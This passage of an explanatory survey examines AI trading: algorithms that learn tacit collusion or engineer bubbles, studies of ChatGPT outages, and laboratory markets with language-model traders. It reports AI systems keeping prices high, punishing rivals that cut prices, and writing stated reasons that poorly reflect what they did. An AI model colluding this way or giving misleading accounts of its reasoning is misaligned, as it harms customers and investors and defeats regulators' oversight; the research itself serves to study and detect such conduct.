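A basic Q-learning program reacts to past events. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a second study by the same three researchers, in which the programs also anticipate how their trades will affect later prices. The market in this study includes trend followers, who buy because the price has been rising, and arbitrageurs with too little money to correct every pricing error.

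Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $50 to $52. The programs buy together until the price reaches $53. Trend followers notice the rise and push the price to $55, and the programs sell to them before the price falls back to $52. After bad news, the programs do the reverse, pushing the price too low and then buying.

This is harder to sustain than placing smaller orders. Once the price is far above the share's value, each program can gain by selling before the other does. And if a program doesn't help start the bubble, there may be no bubble, which leaves its rival with little means of punishing it. In the simulations, the programs overcame both problems without communicating, by learning a more elaborate version of the rule that ties aggressive trading to past prices. When trend following was strong, they made the market considerably less stable.

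Prices overshoot in this study but moved too little in the earlier one, so "collusion" doesn't have one predictable effect on accuracy. Goldstein considers the behaviour behind the overshooting more worrying for market stability. But it depends on plenty of trend followers and few well-funded arbitrageurs. A fund that knew the share was worth $52 could sell at $55, and with enough money it would end the bubble early.

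### Algorithms that quote prices

*Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) studied Q-learning programs acting as market makers. The programs quoted prices to customers, some of whom had better information. They learned to adjust their prices for adverse selection, but still charged a markup over the competitive price.

The markup was larger when the programs got noisier feedback about how profitable their prices were. It was also larger when none of the customers had private information. In the earlier example with 10 informed traders in every 100, competition brings the half-spread to 10 cents. If all the informed traders left, competition should bring it to zero. Programs like these would pass only part of that saving on to customers.

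Quoted spreads also responded more to an increase in adverse selection than to a decrease. Colliard and colleagues suggest that learning programs leave recognisable traces of this kind in market data, which would help regulators, who rarely know what software a firm uses. But people may also be quicker to raise prices than to lower them, so this pattern alone wouldn't identify a program.

The markup that Colliard and colleagues found shrinks as the number of market makers grows, according to an earlier version of their study.

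### Is this just how traders behave?

Aaron Brown, a finance writer and former hedge fund risk manager, objects that this is ordinary market behaviour. He has a point, because informed traders hold back even when they compete. In the two-trader example, competitors buy only 4 units each, although the price would reach the asset's value if each bought 6. The lone insider in Kyle's model holds back even more, without colluding with anyone.

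Brown's objection doesn't explain the difference between 4 units and 3 in the quiet market, because the extra restraint disappeared when the programs no longer had access to the previous price. The objection fits the noisy market better, where each program had simply stopped using a strategy after bad results, as people do. "Collusion" may be a misleading word for that, but the label doesn't change how much noise traders lose.

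The programs also took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down. At one round a second during American trading hours, that would be between three years and 8,500 years. At one round a millisecond, it would be between less than a day and more than eight years, but every round ends with the asset's true value becoming known. Dou and colleagues suggest thinking of the assets as options or futures that are about to expire, and no exchange has contracts that expire every millisecond. The simulated market also never changes, while a real one would change considerably long before the programs had finished learning.

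Firms can get around some of this by training programs in a simulator. The researchers' experiments took at most six hours each on a large group of computers. But their two programs trained together, and each had millions of rounds to adapt to the other. Programs that two firms trained separately wouldn't have adapted to each other, and it's unclear whether both would treat the same price as a trigger for punishment. Goldstein argues that results like these carry over well to real markets because being in a laboratory doesn't change how a program behaves. That avoids a common problem in experiments on people, but it doesn't make the laboratory's market more realistic.

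Free entry also makes collusion harder to sustain. If a third trader joined the two in the example, a cartel would split the same $36 and each trader would earn $12, while competing traders would earn only $9 each. If staying in business cost $10 a round, the third trader would enter a market that colluded but not one that competed. Collusion therefore attracts newcomers, and each newcomer increases the temptation to buy more than the cartel allows. In a cartel of nine, each trader would earn $4 a round, but one of them could make about $11 in a single round by buying more.

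Dou and colleagues tested markets with two to nine programs. With little noise, collusion weakened as the number rose beyond four, prices became more accurate, and liquidity improved. With much noise, prices and liquidity also improved, but the programs' share of the possible cartel gain rose, although the researchers' theory predicts a fall. This makes sense if the learning bias doesn't depend on the programs monitoring each other. However, all the entrants used the same kind of program, and a newcomer without the bias could trade more.

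Better software therefore seriously threatens collusion of the "stupid" kind. In the noisy market, a program with a low forgetting rate learned more accurately and took profits from a rival with a high one. When both had very low rates, most of the extra profit vanished. Dou and colleagues reply that firms may avoid improving their programs because they would all end up poorer. Programs allowed to choose their own forgetting rates did settle on high ones. But it seems unlikely that trading firms would hold back, since they already spend heavily to be a few nanoseconds faster than each other.

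### Do language models learn the same habits?

A language model doesn't need millions of rounds, because its training has already covered a great deal about prices and competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms, and prices stayed above the competitive level. The models' output also included statements about wanting to avoid price wars. If language models can keep prices high within a few hundred rounds, long training times won't protect competition.

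One piece of evidence for punishment in that study was that a firm's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model whose only goal was profit in the current round. Even a firm that isn't trying to punish its rival will lower its price somewhat when the rival does, because that maximizes its immediate profit. To separate the two explanations, Tran and Yu forced one firm to cut its price by 10% and checked whether the other cut its price by more than immediate profit would justify.

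Of the nine untrained models tested in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished a rival for cutting its price. It matched the whole cut, whereas a firm maximising its current profit would have matched only about 37% of it. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. In the trading market, no language model punished a rival unless the researchers told it to. The models there earned no more than competing traders would, so they had no collusive profits to protect. Orders that looked collusive came mostly from fixed rules that ignored market conditions.

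Training could change this. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train small language models to earn profits in the pricing game. A model trained against copies of itself learned to charge a fixed markup regardless of its rival's price. When trained against a rival that kept undercutting it, the model learned to match the cuts. The researchers then paired this price-matching model with a copy of itself, and both kept prices high, although neither had been trained to collude. In four of nine training runs, a firm that cut its price by 10% lost money because the other matched the cut.

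The collusion was fragile. Small price cuts were still profitable, and in two of the nine runs the copies ended up in a price war. Whether competing firms use the same model also matters. Keppo and colleagues, cited by Tran and Yu, found that language models collude less when they differ from each other.

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) directly compared Q-learning programs with language models in a game about withdrawing money from a mutual fund. Suppose 100 investors have $1 each in a fund, 50 of them withdraw, and the fund has to sell $55 of assets to raise the $50. The other 50 investors are left with $45, or 90 cents each, before any later gains. Investors who expect others to withdraw therefore have a reason to withdraw too, unless the fund's prospects are good enough to make staying worthwhile.

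Both kinds of investor withdrew when prospects were very poor and stayed when they were very good. In between, the Q-learning programs settled on the same cutoff, while the language models predicted each other's choices differently, so some left and some stayed. The researchers then added a risk that the fund's investment would fail, without changing its average return. This made little difference to the language models, which calculated the average return. The Q-learning programs withdrew far too often, because after a few failures they stopped trying the option of staying.

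This same process produced "artificial stupidity" in the noisy trading market. The language models did not show it, which is a good reason not to assume that Q-learning results apply to language-model trading agents. Language models may still be able to coordinate, since their decisions moved closer together when each received a slightly inaccurate private signal about the fund's prospects. Anand and colleagues also studied withdrawals rather than trades, and their game had no repeated rounds in which the language models could learn to punish each other.

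### What the law looks for

Competition law mainly targets agreements between people. According to Goldstein, market regulators look for evidence of communication or intent because they believe people could hardly collude without them. This approach would miss both kinds of collusion in the simulations, because the programs exchanged no messages and their owners had only asked them for the highest profit.

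The noisy market is especially difficult for the law because investigators wouldn't even find a threat. Each program places small orders because it has underestimated the profit from large ones, and a trader has no duty to buy 4 units instead of 3. The case would be easier if the competing firms all got their software from one supplier, because investigators would at least have contracts and a shared program to examine. Dou and colleagues compare this arrangement to a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which a common supplier helps its customers coordinate.

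The reasons Tran and Yu's language models wrote down for their decisions were a poor guide to what the models did. Several wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. A regulator who relied on such notes as evidence of intent would accuse some harmless programs and could miss a harmful one that never mentioned its rivals.

Goldstein thinks regulators may need a different approach for programs. They could look at results, such as unusually high profits, but Tran and Yu trained pairs of models that charged the same prices and earned the same profits, even though only some of the pairs punished price cuts. A regulator could instead run copies of firms' programs in a simulated market, as the researchers did, force one to deviate from the shared pattern and see how the others respond. This would identify threats of punishment without any evidence of intent. But firms would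 have to hand over some of their most valuable secrets, and the result might depend on how realistic the simulation was.

### Has it happened in a real market?

Nobody has shown that learning algorithms collude in a real financial market. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, when he chaired the SEC, said machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but they give no supporting data. The SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, but this is very different from informed traders letting competing Q-learning programs choose their order sizes.

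Market data can't yet show whether learning algorithms have stopped competing, because researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms. High profits or dominance by a few firms wouldn't prove that they had, since the six firms that won most of London's races for stale quotes were competing hard.

The closest real-world evidence comes from outside finance. Dou and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues as evidence that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion and higher prices. But a petrol station owner can see exactly what a nearby competitor charges, while a trader usually has to guess whether a rival has stopped colluding from a price that many other people have also moved.

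## What happened to stock trading when ChatGPT went offline

Researchers can't tell from an order whether a language model influenced it, so ChatGPT's effect on markets is hard to measure. Comparing days of heavy and light ChatGPT use doesn't help much, because people ask more questions when there is a lot of news, and news moves prices anyway. An unexpected outage avoids this problem. Investors all lose access at once, usually for a reason unrelated to shares, so any sudden change in trading is probably due to the loss of ChatGPT.

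Suppose ChatGPT fails from 1 p.m. to 3 p.m. on a Tuesday. Researchers compare each stock's trading in those two hours with its trading at the same time on other days. They match the hours because trading is busier near the open and the close.

### What an outage can measure

The comparison is fair only if the stock market didn't cause the outage. Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) uses OpenAI's incident reports to identify the causes of 11 of the 21 outages it studies. These causes included software bugs, database problems and a data-centre power failure, none of which is obviously linked to share prices. Overload is a bigger worry, because a burst of market news could send more people to ChatGPT and also change how they trade. Wu's *AIDA* (2026), an archive of 5,868 AI and cloud service failures, attributes 19% of the AI-model disruptions with a known cause to overload. But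 a burst of news normally increases trading, so outages caused by overload would tend to hide a fall in volume rather than create one.

Outages are also short, so they can show how trading changes while ChatGPT is down, but not directly whether prices become more informative, because research can take weeks or months to affect a price. Someone who used ChatGPT to study a company on Monday can still use what they learned during an outage on Tuesday.

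ChatGPT had about 60% of American chatbot users in 2025, according to figures that Cheng, Hu and Li cite in their study of disagreement between models. If users can switch to another model when it goes offline, studies of ChatGPT outages alone understate the effect of language models on the stock market. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic designed a 2026 study to address this problem, which LeCompte describes in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* They use outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March 2023 and November 2025, and separate those that hit one provider from those that hit several. They then examine how share prices react to news released during outages that last past the market's close. If prices react more slowly when several providers fail than when only one does, switching probably hides some of the effect in the other studies.

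Researchers will have many new outages to study. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* counts 51 days of serious disruption across four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier, though 39 of the 51 affected Claude. In early September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed at the same time, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026).

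These studies measure what happens when people lose a chatbot, which may be quite different from what happens when autonomous agents lose their language model. In Wu's data from the Ethereum blockchain, about a third fewer accounts than usual released new trading programs on the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, probably because their owners write code with AI. But the programs already running carried on, and arbitrage trading stayed at 99% of its normal rate during AI outages. (Forced sales of borrowers' collateral did become rarer, but these depend on price swings, and Wu leaves the cause open.) These programs don't need a language model to run, whereas a language-model trading agent couldn't make any decisions while its model was offline.

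### Less trading, especially after news

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages. They studied eight outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. Two articles from the researchers' university disagree about the size of the fall. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts it at roughly 6%.

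Trading volume began to fall about half an hour into an outage. If programs had been relying on ChatGPT to place orders, volume would have dropped immediately, so investors were more likely using it to read and analyse information. Volume also fell more for companies that had published news just before or during the outage, when help with reading is most useful.

Both professionals and private investors seem to have used ChatGPT for trading. During outages, volume fell more for shares held by institutions that trade often, and institutions cut their trading more than private investors did. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses outages to study hedge funds' returns. Private investors' trades began to match AI readings of the news almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and stopped matching them during outages, according to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level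 the playing field for retail investors* (2025).

Cheng, Lin and Zhao also found that price impact and the variance of returns fell during outages. Their 2024 draft, *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, reported narrower bid-ask spreads too. They conclude that ChatGPT normally helps some investors trade on better information, and that fewer do so during outages.

### Twenty-one outages and the market for private investors' trades

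Xiaoxue He's study focuses on retail (individual) investors in 2023 and 2024. It compares trading during 21 outages with trading in the same five-minute intervals on the previous five trading days, using 2,340 American stocks that retail investors trade heavily. The data don't show who placed each order, so she identified retail trades from the fractions of a cent by which brokers improve their customers' prices.

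The t-statistic in the table is each estimate divided by its standard error. By convention, researchers call an estimate statistically significant when its t-statistic is above about 2, and marginal when it is between about 1.65 and 2.

| Measure | Change during outages | t-statistic (without sign) |
|---|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% | 2.3 |
| Price impact | −15% | 2.0 |
| Quoted spread | −2.5% | 2.5 |
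| Effective spread | −4.4% | 2.2 |
| Volatility within five minutes | −9% | 2.2 |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% | 4.0 |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% | 4.8 |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% | 2.9 |

Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes trading more expensive and markets less stable. She argues that it gives many investors the same opinion, so their mistakes no longer cancel out. If so, an outage would calm the whole market more than it calms any single share, and the last three rows suggest this is what happened.

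Market-wide volatility fell by more than a quarter, a surprisingly large drop. Retail investors do only a minority of share trading, and their volume fell by less than 6%. Institutions also lost ChatGPT and may account for some of the effect, but the drop still seems too big to come from a change in how some investors read the news.

Chance could explain part of the result, because there are only 21 outages from which to measure something that all shares have in common, and millions of observations of individual shares add little. One of the longest outages, on March 20, 2023, is compared with four days in the week after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when markets were so turbulent that almost any later day would have looked calm by comparison.

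The study includes several checks, such as pretending that each outage happened a day earlier, which mostly produces no effect. But these checks don't cover price impact or market-wide volatility. Without the outages that began before 10 a.m., the fall in the effective spread is only marginally significant and the fall in five-minute volatility is no longer significant. The estimates don't shrink, so the remaining outages may just be too few to measure the effects precisely.

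### Two explanations for a smaller price impact

Both studies find that price impact falls when ChatGPT is offline, but their conclusions differ on whether this is good. In the earlier example of price impact, a purchase moved the midpoint by 1.5 cents. During an outage, the same purchase might move it by only 1 cent.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao would say that some buyers normally use ChatGPT to understand company news, so their purchases suggest that the share is worth more than its price. Without ChatGPT, purchases contain less information, so market makers adjust their prices less in response. Trading is cheaper, but the price takes longer to reflect the news.

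According to Xiaoxue He, many retail investors normally buy at the same time because ChatGPT has told them similar things, and their combined buying pushes the price higher than the news justifies. When ChatGPT is offline, they trade less alike, and in this explanation the smaller price impact means the market is working better.

The narrower spread doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it. Price impact in her study averages about 2 basis points and falls by 0.3 during outages, while the effective spread averages about 9 and falls by 0.4. The fall in price impact therefore accounts for most of the fall in the spread, and the amount market makers keep hardly changes, which suggests that outages don't make them compete harder. Both explanations also predict lower volatility, since prices move less whether less information reaches them or fewer people overreact.

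Ecker and colleagues, whom Xiaoxue He cites, studied the questions people asked a large AI provider. They found that heavier use coincided with more informed trading and worse liquidity. The Glosten-Milgrom argument predicts worse liquidity when more customers are informed, so worse liquidity alone isn't evidence of herding.

### Do prices bounce back?

If investors bought because they understood the news, the price should stay up, but if they overreacted, it should fall back within days. To distinguish between these explanations, Xiaoxue He tested whether prices reverse after heavy retail buying or selling, and whether they reverse less when ChatGPT is offline.

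On ordinary days, she found that prices reversed after retail selling. When all retail trades in a five-minute interval were sales, the price fell about 0.01% more over the next ten minutes than it did after an interval with equal buying and selling. Over the three days following that day, it rose about 0.2%. The rebound is around 16 times as large as the fall, so it is probably not just a correction of that fall, though the price may also have dropped during the interval itself.

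The evidence that ChatGPT causes this reversal is weak. The reversal was smaller during outages, but the difference is only marginally significant after one and three days (t-statistics of 1.88 and 1.87) and not significant after five (1.08). The result is stronger for selling that recent trades and price changes don't explain, with a t-statistic of 2.79 at three days. However, a placebo test that dates the outages a day earlier produces a marginally significant effect at five days that is larger than the real one.

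The results for buying suggest the opposite. She writes that outages made no significant difference to them, but her table shows a significant difference at three days, also with a t-statistic of 2.79. Prices did worse after heavy retail buying when ChatGPT was offline than when it was working. If that estimate is right, ChatGPT was helping retail investors choose what to buy, as Cheng, Lin and Zhao's explanation would predict. But she reports seven time horizons for buying and seven for selling, so it would be unwise to rely much on any one estimate.

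### Did ChatGPT make investors trade alike?

Herding should make retail trading one-sided, with most people buying a share or most people selling it. Xiaoxue He found no significant difference in one-sidedness between outages and normal periods, and the estimate suggests slightly more one-sided trading during outages. This is the study's most direct test of herding, and it doesn't support the herding explanation.

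She relies instead on less direct evidence. The balance between retail buying and selling varied more from one interval to the next during outages, which she takes to mean that ChatGPT normally makes investors' decisions more uniform. But the increase is only about 1% or 2%, and a balance calculated from fewer trades varies more anyway. Her measures of disagreement also rose during outages, but one of them subtracts trading in the whole market from retail trading in a share, so it could have risen because institutions cut back more than retail investors did.

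Price data support her argument somewhat better. The largest common pattern in share prices within an industry explained 20.8% of price movements in normal periods and 14.1% during outages, so shares seem to have moved together more when ChatGPT was available. This could be because investors shared a mistake, or because many of them understood the same industry news correctly.

She also found that retail investors were more likely to trade against overnight price moves during outages, which helps liquidity because they sell to eager buyers and buy from eager sellers. This result is statistically solid, but the change is small. After a share rose 1% overnight, the percentage of retail trades that were purchases minus the percentage that were sales fell by about 0.3 points normally and 1.7 points during an outage. This change seems too small to explain the 15% reduction in price impact on its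 own.

Cheng, Hu and Li found that disagreement among models predicted returns less well during outages, which also seems at odds with the idea that ChatGPT makes everyone agree. The finding suggests that ChatGPT normally adds to disagreement in the market, perhaps because its users and the users of other models get different answers.

### More informative prices in the long run

Cheng, Lin and Zhao tested their explanation by asking whether ChatGPT makes prices more informative over longer periods. They measured AI-assisted trading in each share by how much trading dropped when ChatGPT failed, reasoning that a sharp drop meant the share's investors relied heavily on ChatGPT. Shares with more AI-assisted trading tended to have more informative prices in the long run.

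Price informativeness is the right outcome to look at, because herding on mistakes should reduce it. But this comparison loses the main advantage of an outage study. An outage takes ChatGPT away from everyone for reasons unrelated to any company, whereas investors choose which companies to study with ChatGPT. They may choose companies that publish a lot of news or have many professional shareholders, and those companies' prices might be more informative anyway. The measure is also imprecise for any one share, because it comes from only eight outages totaling about 16 hours. The 2024 draft describes the result as early evidence.

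Neither test settles the dispute. Xiaoxue He's test is better designed to show what ChatGPT causes, but its results are mostly marginal and partly contradict each other. Cheng, Lin and Zhao's test measures the right thing but is less able to show cause and effect. On balance, the evidence that ChatGPT helps some investors trade on information is somewhat better than the evidence that it makes retail investors overreact.

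Both effects could also exist, but in different stocks. Signs of overreaction were weaker at companies with many recent announcements, and Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading fell most at companies with fresh news. ChatGPT may help people understand a document they give it, but lead many of them to the same poorly supported opinion when there is little to read.

### Could the benefits shrink as more people use it?

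*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* combines the two explanations in a model. The first investors who use a language model bring new information into prices. Later users mostly add the same information and the same errors. As adoption grows, market efficiency therefore rises and then falls.

The study also found that variance ratios rose during ChatGPT outages, which it interprets as slower price discovery, though a rise means lower efficiency only if the ratio was already at least one. Shares whose investors relied more on ChatGPT became more efficiently priced after its launch, but the gains peaked about ten and a half months later, around mid-October 2023.

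This could explain why Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who studied only outages before the peak, are more optimistic. But it can't fully explain the difference, because two-thirds of the outages Xiaoxue He studied also came before the peak. A single rise and fall is also weak evidence for a general rule about adoption. OpenAI changed ChatGPT several times during that period and competitors launched chatbots, which would make reliance on ChatGPT a poorer measure of who was using AI. Lee reports that Cheng himself thinks the gains may depend on relatively few people using ChatGPT to trade.

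### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

A longer interruption occurred in Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT from March 31 to April 28, 2023, after the data protection authority found that it broke privacy law. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that bid-ask spreads on Italian shares widened during the ban, although spreads in America narrowed during outages. Italian spreads widened most at companies with few analysts and few institutional investors, and less at those with many foreign investors, who could still use ChatGPT. Analysts in Italy also published fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

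The difference may be because an outage affects everyone, while the ban affected only people in Italy. Italian investors may have found it harder to keep up with foreigners, which would increase adverse selection. But the ban also reduced the value of the companies most exposed to generative AI by about 9% compared with less exposed ones, and uncertainty about a company's future widens spreads whether or not investors have a chatbot. Some people also got around the ban with software that hid their location.

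Even-Tov and colleagues, also cited by Xiaoxue He, studied individual investors' accounts during the ban. The prices of the shares each investor held moved more closely together, and portfolios became riskier without earning more. ChatGPT may therefore help people spread their risks, a benefit that studies of a few hours of trading can't detect.

### AI-written posts on two websites

People also encounter language models' output without opening a chatbot. *Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 130,000 articles and posts about shares from June 2022 to December 2024. Some came from Seeking Alpha, where editors review every article, and the rest from WallStreetBets, a barely moderated Reddit forum popular with retail traders. A commercial detection program estimated the probability that AI had written each one.

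Over the five days after an AI-written article appeared on Seeking Alpha, the volatility and spread of the share it covered fell slightly. After an AI-written post on WallStreetBets, trading volume and volatility rose, spreads did not narrow, and the odds of an extreme, lottery-like gain that day were 57% higher. On both sites, readers agreed with each other more in their comments on AI-written pieces, so similar opinions did not always coincide with worse market conditions.

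Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Seeking Alpha's editors, but the two sites also have very different readers. Authors also choose when to use AI. On WallStreetBets, they used it about 50% more after heavy retail buying, when a share may already have been heading for an extreme gain. Reverse causation is less of a problem on Seeking Alpha because its editors typically take 10 to 14 hours to review an article, so the author can't be reacting to that day's price.

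## How language models trade in laboratory markets

Outages only show what happens when people lose a chatbot. Laboratory markets can show how well language models trade for themselves, because the experimenter decides what the goods are worth and knows which traders are models. Economists have run such markets with human volunteers for decades and recently began replacing the volunteers with language models. In some of these experiments the models trade more sensibly than people, and in others they trade much worse.

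### Repeating Vernon Smith's auction

In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that people can find the competitive price of a good even if each person knows only what the good is worth to them. He used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices, as they do in a limit order book.

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated the experiment with language models. Eleven buyers each have a private limit on what they can pay, from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers have minimum prices over the same range. At $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so this is the competitive price. If the right traders find each other, they gain $7.50 in total. (The sixth trade adds nothing to this, because it is between a buyer and a seller who both value the good at exactly $2.00.)

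Each round lasts up to 300 turns. In each turn the software picks an agent that hasn't traded yet, and the agent can either improve on the best bid or ask, or accept the other side's offer. It sees its own limit, the current best offers and everything that has happened so far. The researchers ran five rounds with each group of agents and repeated this ten times for each of three models. The table shows the fifth round.

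| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | Not reported |

Price dispersion is the typical distance between the price of a trade and $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. By the fifth round, people typically traded 7 cents away from $2.00, while Gemini's agents traded 56 cents away. GPT-5.4 mini was the only model whose prices clearly settled down over the five rounds, and its final dispersion was about the same as people's in the first round, which was 11.8%. Gemini's markets got worse for a while, falling from 83% of the possible gains in the first round to 58% in the fourth.

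The human figures seem to come from a single session, since every round has a whole number of trades, whereas the models' figures are averages. Another group of people might have ended at 2% or 6%. But later experiments have repeatedly found the same convergence, so the gap between people and models is probably real. Struski and colleagues also conclude that people divide the goods more efficiently, but they give no efficiency figure for Smith's traders, so this conclusion rests on prices and the number of trades.

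### Why the smallest model did best

GPT-5.4 did badly because its agents held out for better prices. They usually improved on the best offer by one cent and rarely accepted the other side's price until the gap had almost closed. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50, closing the gap this way takes 100 successful offers, and a round has only 300 turns. The agents averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round. In the fifth round they missed out on about $2.50 of the $7.50.

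GPT-5.4 mini's sellers conceded just as little, but its buyers conceded more. Nearly 40% of the buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents, and they accepted asks about 25 cents above the best bid. These concessions allowed trades to happen and probably explain why the average price stayed above $2.00.

Holding out explains Gemini's results less well. Its agents accepted gaps of about 50 cents, so they often traded before competition had narrowed the range of prices, which left prices scattered. The model that did best was between the other two in how readily it accepted offers. The experiment tested only three models, two of them from the same developer, so it can't show that smaller models are generally better traders, and Struski and colleagues don't claim that it does.

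The instructions may partly explain why the agents didn't trade more. Each buyer was told to buy "at the lowest possible price" and each seller to sell at the highest, with no guidance on how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading. The agents also couldn't see how many turns were left. A model that follows instructions closely might well keep waiting for a better price in these conditions, and might behave differently if the prompt included the fact that an unsold good earns nothing. More turns would probably have produced more trades too, but slow bargaining is itself a drawback because prices are unreliable until it finishes.

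Struski and colleagues argue that if language models miss the competitive price even when they aren't colluding, prices away from that level are weak evidence of collusion between them. Researchers often treat such prices as a sign that sellers are coordinating.

Models can also trade too much. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) repeats an experiment in which expert sellers know more than their customers. About 50% to 60% of sellers took part when the traders were human. When they were models, nearly all sellers often took part, but customers concentrated on fewer sellers than in the human version, and some agents kept trading when they would have earned more by staying out.

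### Pricing an asset of known value

Models have often done better in experiments where they trade an asset whose value they can calculate. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a well-known design that regularly produces bubbles among people. Traders can hold cash, which earns 5% a period, or shares, which each pay 0.40 or 1.00 a period with equal odds. A share pays 0.70 on average, which is 5% of 14, so at a price of 14 it earns the same as cash. The experimenter also buys back every share for 14 at the end, so traders have no reason to pay more than that unless they expect to resell for even more.

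In 19 markets with human traders, the average price was typically about 21 away from the true value. Six language models were then tested in three markets each, with 20 copies of the same model trading in each market. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each kept the price within about 1 of the true value. Prices in the GPT-3.5 markets, the least accurate of the six, were typically off by about 5.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used nearly the same market with 14 models and got less reassuring results, even though they told the agents in the prompt that the share was always worth exactly 14. The table shows the typical gap between price and value in each study, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap.

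| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Most accurate model | 0.7 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Under 0.1 (DeepSeek V3) |
| Least accurate model | 5.1 (GPT-3.5) | 10.7 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| People | 20.7 | Not tested |

The two models that had priced the share most accurately in the first study produced clear bubbles in the second. The second market was shorter, with 20 periods instead of 30, and its instructions were worded differently, but it isn't obvious why either change should matter so much. Results also varied between versions of the same model. Llama 3.1 was the least accurate, while its successor, Llama 3.3, was typically off by only about 0.2. So a finding that "language models don't form bubbles" may apply only to particular models and prompts.

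Ouyang and Sui found some human habits behind the bubbles. After a price rise, agents expected further rises, and they were more likely to sell shares that had gained than shares that had lost. When the price was above 14, they wrote more often in their reasoning about buying an overpriced share to resell it. But Ouyang and Sui count any price above 14 as a bubble, so some of this reasoning may have come from markets where the share was only slightly overpriced.

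### Do models follow the crowd?

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) tests whether language models ignore their own information and copy other traders. It repeats an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and chooses whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A market maker adjusts the price after each trade.

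In the first version, everyone knows that there is news about the asset, and the price already fully reflects earlier trades. The best strategy is therefore always to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. Four language models did this in 61% of decisions on average and never herded, while the professionals did it in 46%. The models differed widely, with Llama 3 following its signals 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 37%.

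In the second version, the market maker doesn't know whether there is any news, so the price reacts too little to each trade. The models followed their signals in 97% of decisions, and the professionals did so in 51%. Following the signal often lost money in this version, although Hansen and Lee call it rational. In one session, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, and so decided to sell on a bad signal. Its calculation left out the information in the other traders' purchases. With that information included, the asset was worth 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so buying was right either way.

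Herding of this kind would have been the most profitable choice in about 37% of the models' decisions, but they never did it. When Hansen and Lee added a prompt that told the models when herding was profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions and their average expected profit roughly quadrupled. A firm that wants profitable agents would have good reason to write such a prompt.

The models' mistake helps make prices more accurate, because a trader who follows a private signal adds new information to the price. If every trader copied the first few, the price would never reflect what the later ones knew.

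However, this experiment provides little evidence about the herding that worries regulators, in which many investors get the same wrong answer from similar models, because Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own signal. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, every agent received the false commentary at the same time.

The models also reasoned less logically than their scores suggest. When Hansen and Lee used green for good signals and red for bad ones, the models followed their signals 99% of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, that figure fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on a bad signal or sold on a good one.

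### Agents that do as they are told

Prompts can change prices as well as individual decisions. Ouyang and Sui wrote 20 pairs of prompts and gave each prompt to every agent in a market. In each pair, one prompt encouraged a habit of thought and the other discouraged it. They describe the results as scores for the agents' reasoning, but those scores run from 0 to 1 and the reported figures are between 14 and 23, so the figures are almost certainly average prices.

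With ordinary instructions, the average was about 17. It rose to about 22 when the prompt told agents to chase price trends, and to 22.5 when it encouraged them to believe that a new era had made old valuations irrelevant. It fell to 14.7 when the prompt told them to rely on the share's value instead of past prices. Most of the prompts encouraging a bad habit had no reliable effect, but one that told agents to be more afraid of losses lowered the average to 14.1, closer to the true value than any of the prompts meant to make them more rational.

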